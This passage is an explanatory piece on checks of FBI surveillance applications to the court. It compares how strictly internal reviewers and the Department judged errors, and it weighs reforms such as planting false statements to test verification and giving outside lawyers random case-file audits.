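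The internal checkers also seem to have been lenient. The Inspector General looked at 34 of their reports, in which they had listed about 390 problems and judged none of them material. The Department later judged four of the 209 errors in the 29 audited applications to be material. At that rate, seven or eight of the 390 would have been material. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Department judged errors more strictly once an outsider and the court were watching.

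Some later reforms address omissions and who is responsible for the facts. In May 2020 the Department's lawyers began checking a sample of applications for material facts that agents had left out. Since July 2021 the case agent has usually sworn to the facts, rather than a headquarters manager with little first-hand knowledge. The Inspector General also recommended that the FBI consider having someone outside the investigation verify the file before the application goes to court. The Department could test this verification by planting a false statement in some drafts and removing it before filing if nobody catches it.

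The court could also combine the two kinds of check by giving outside lawyers the complete case files for a random sample of applications. Thirty a year would be about 12% of the 2025 total. The lawyers would need security clearance and considerable time. Urgent requests could not wait for their review, but the lawyers could examine them before the first renewal, when the judge has to decide again whether the surveillance should continue.
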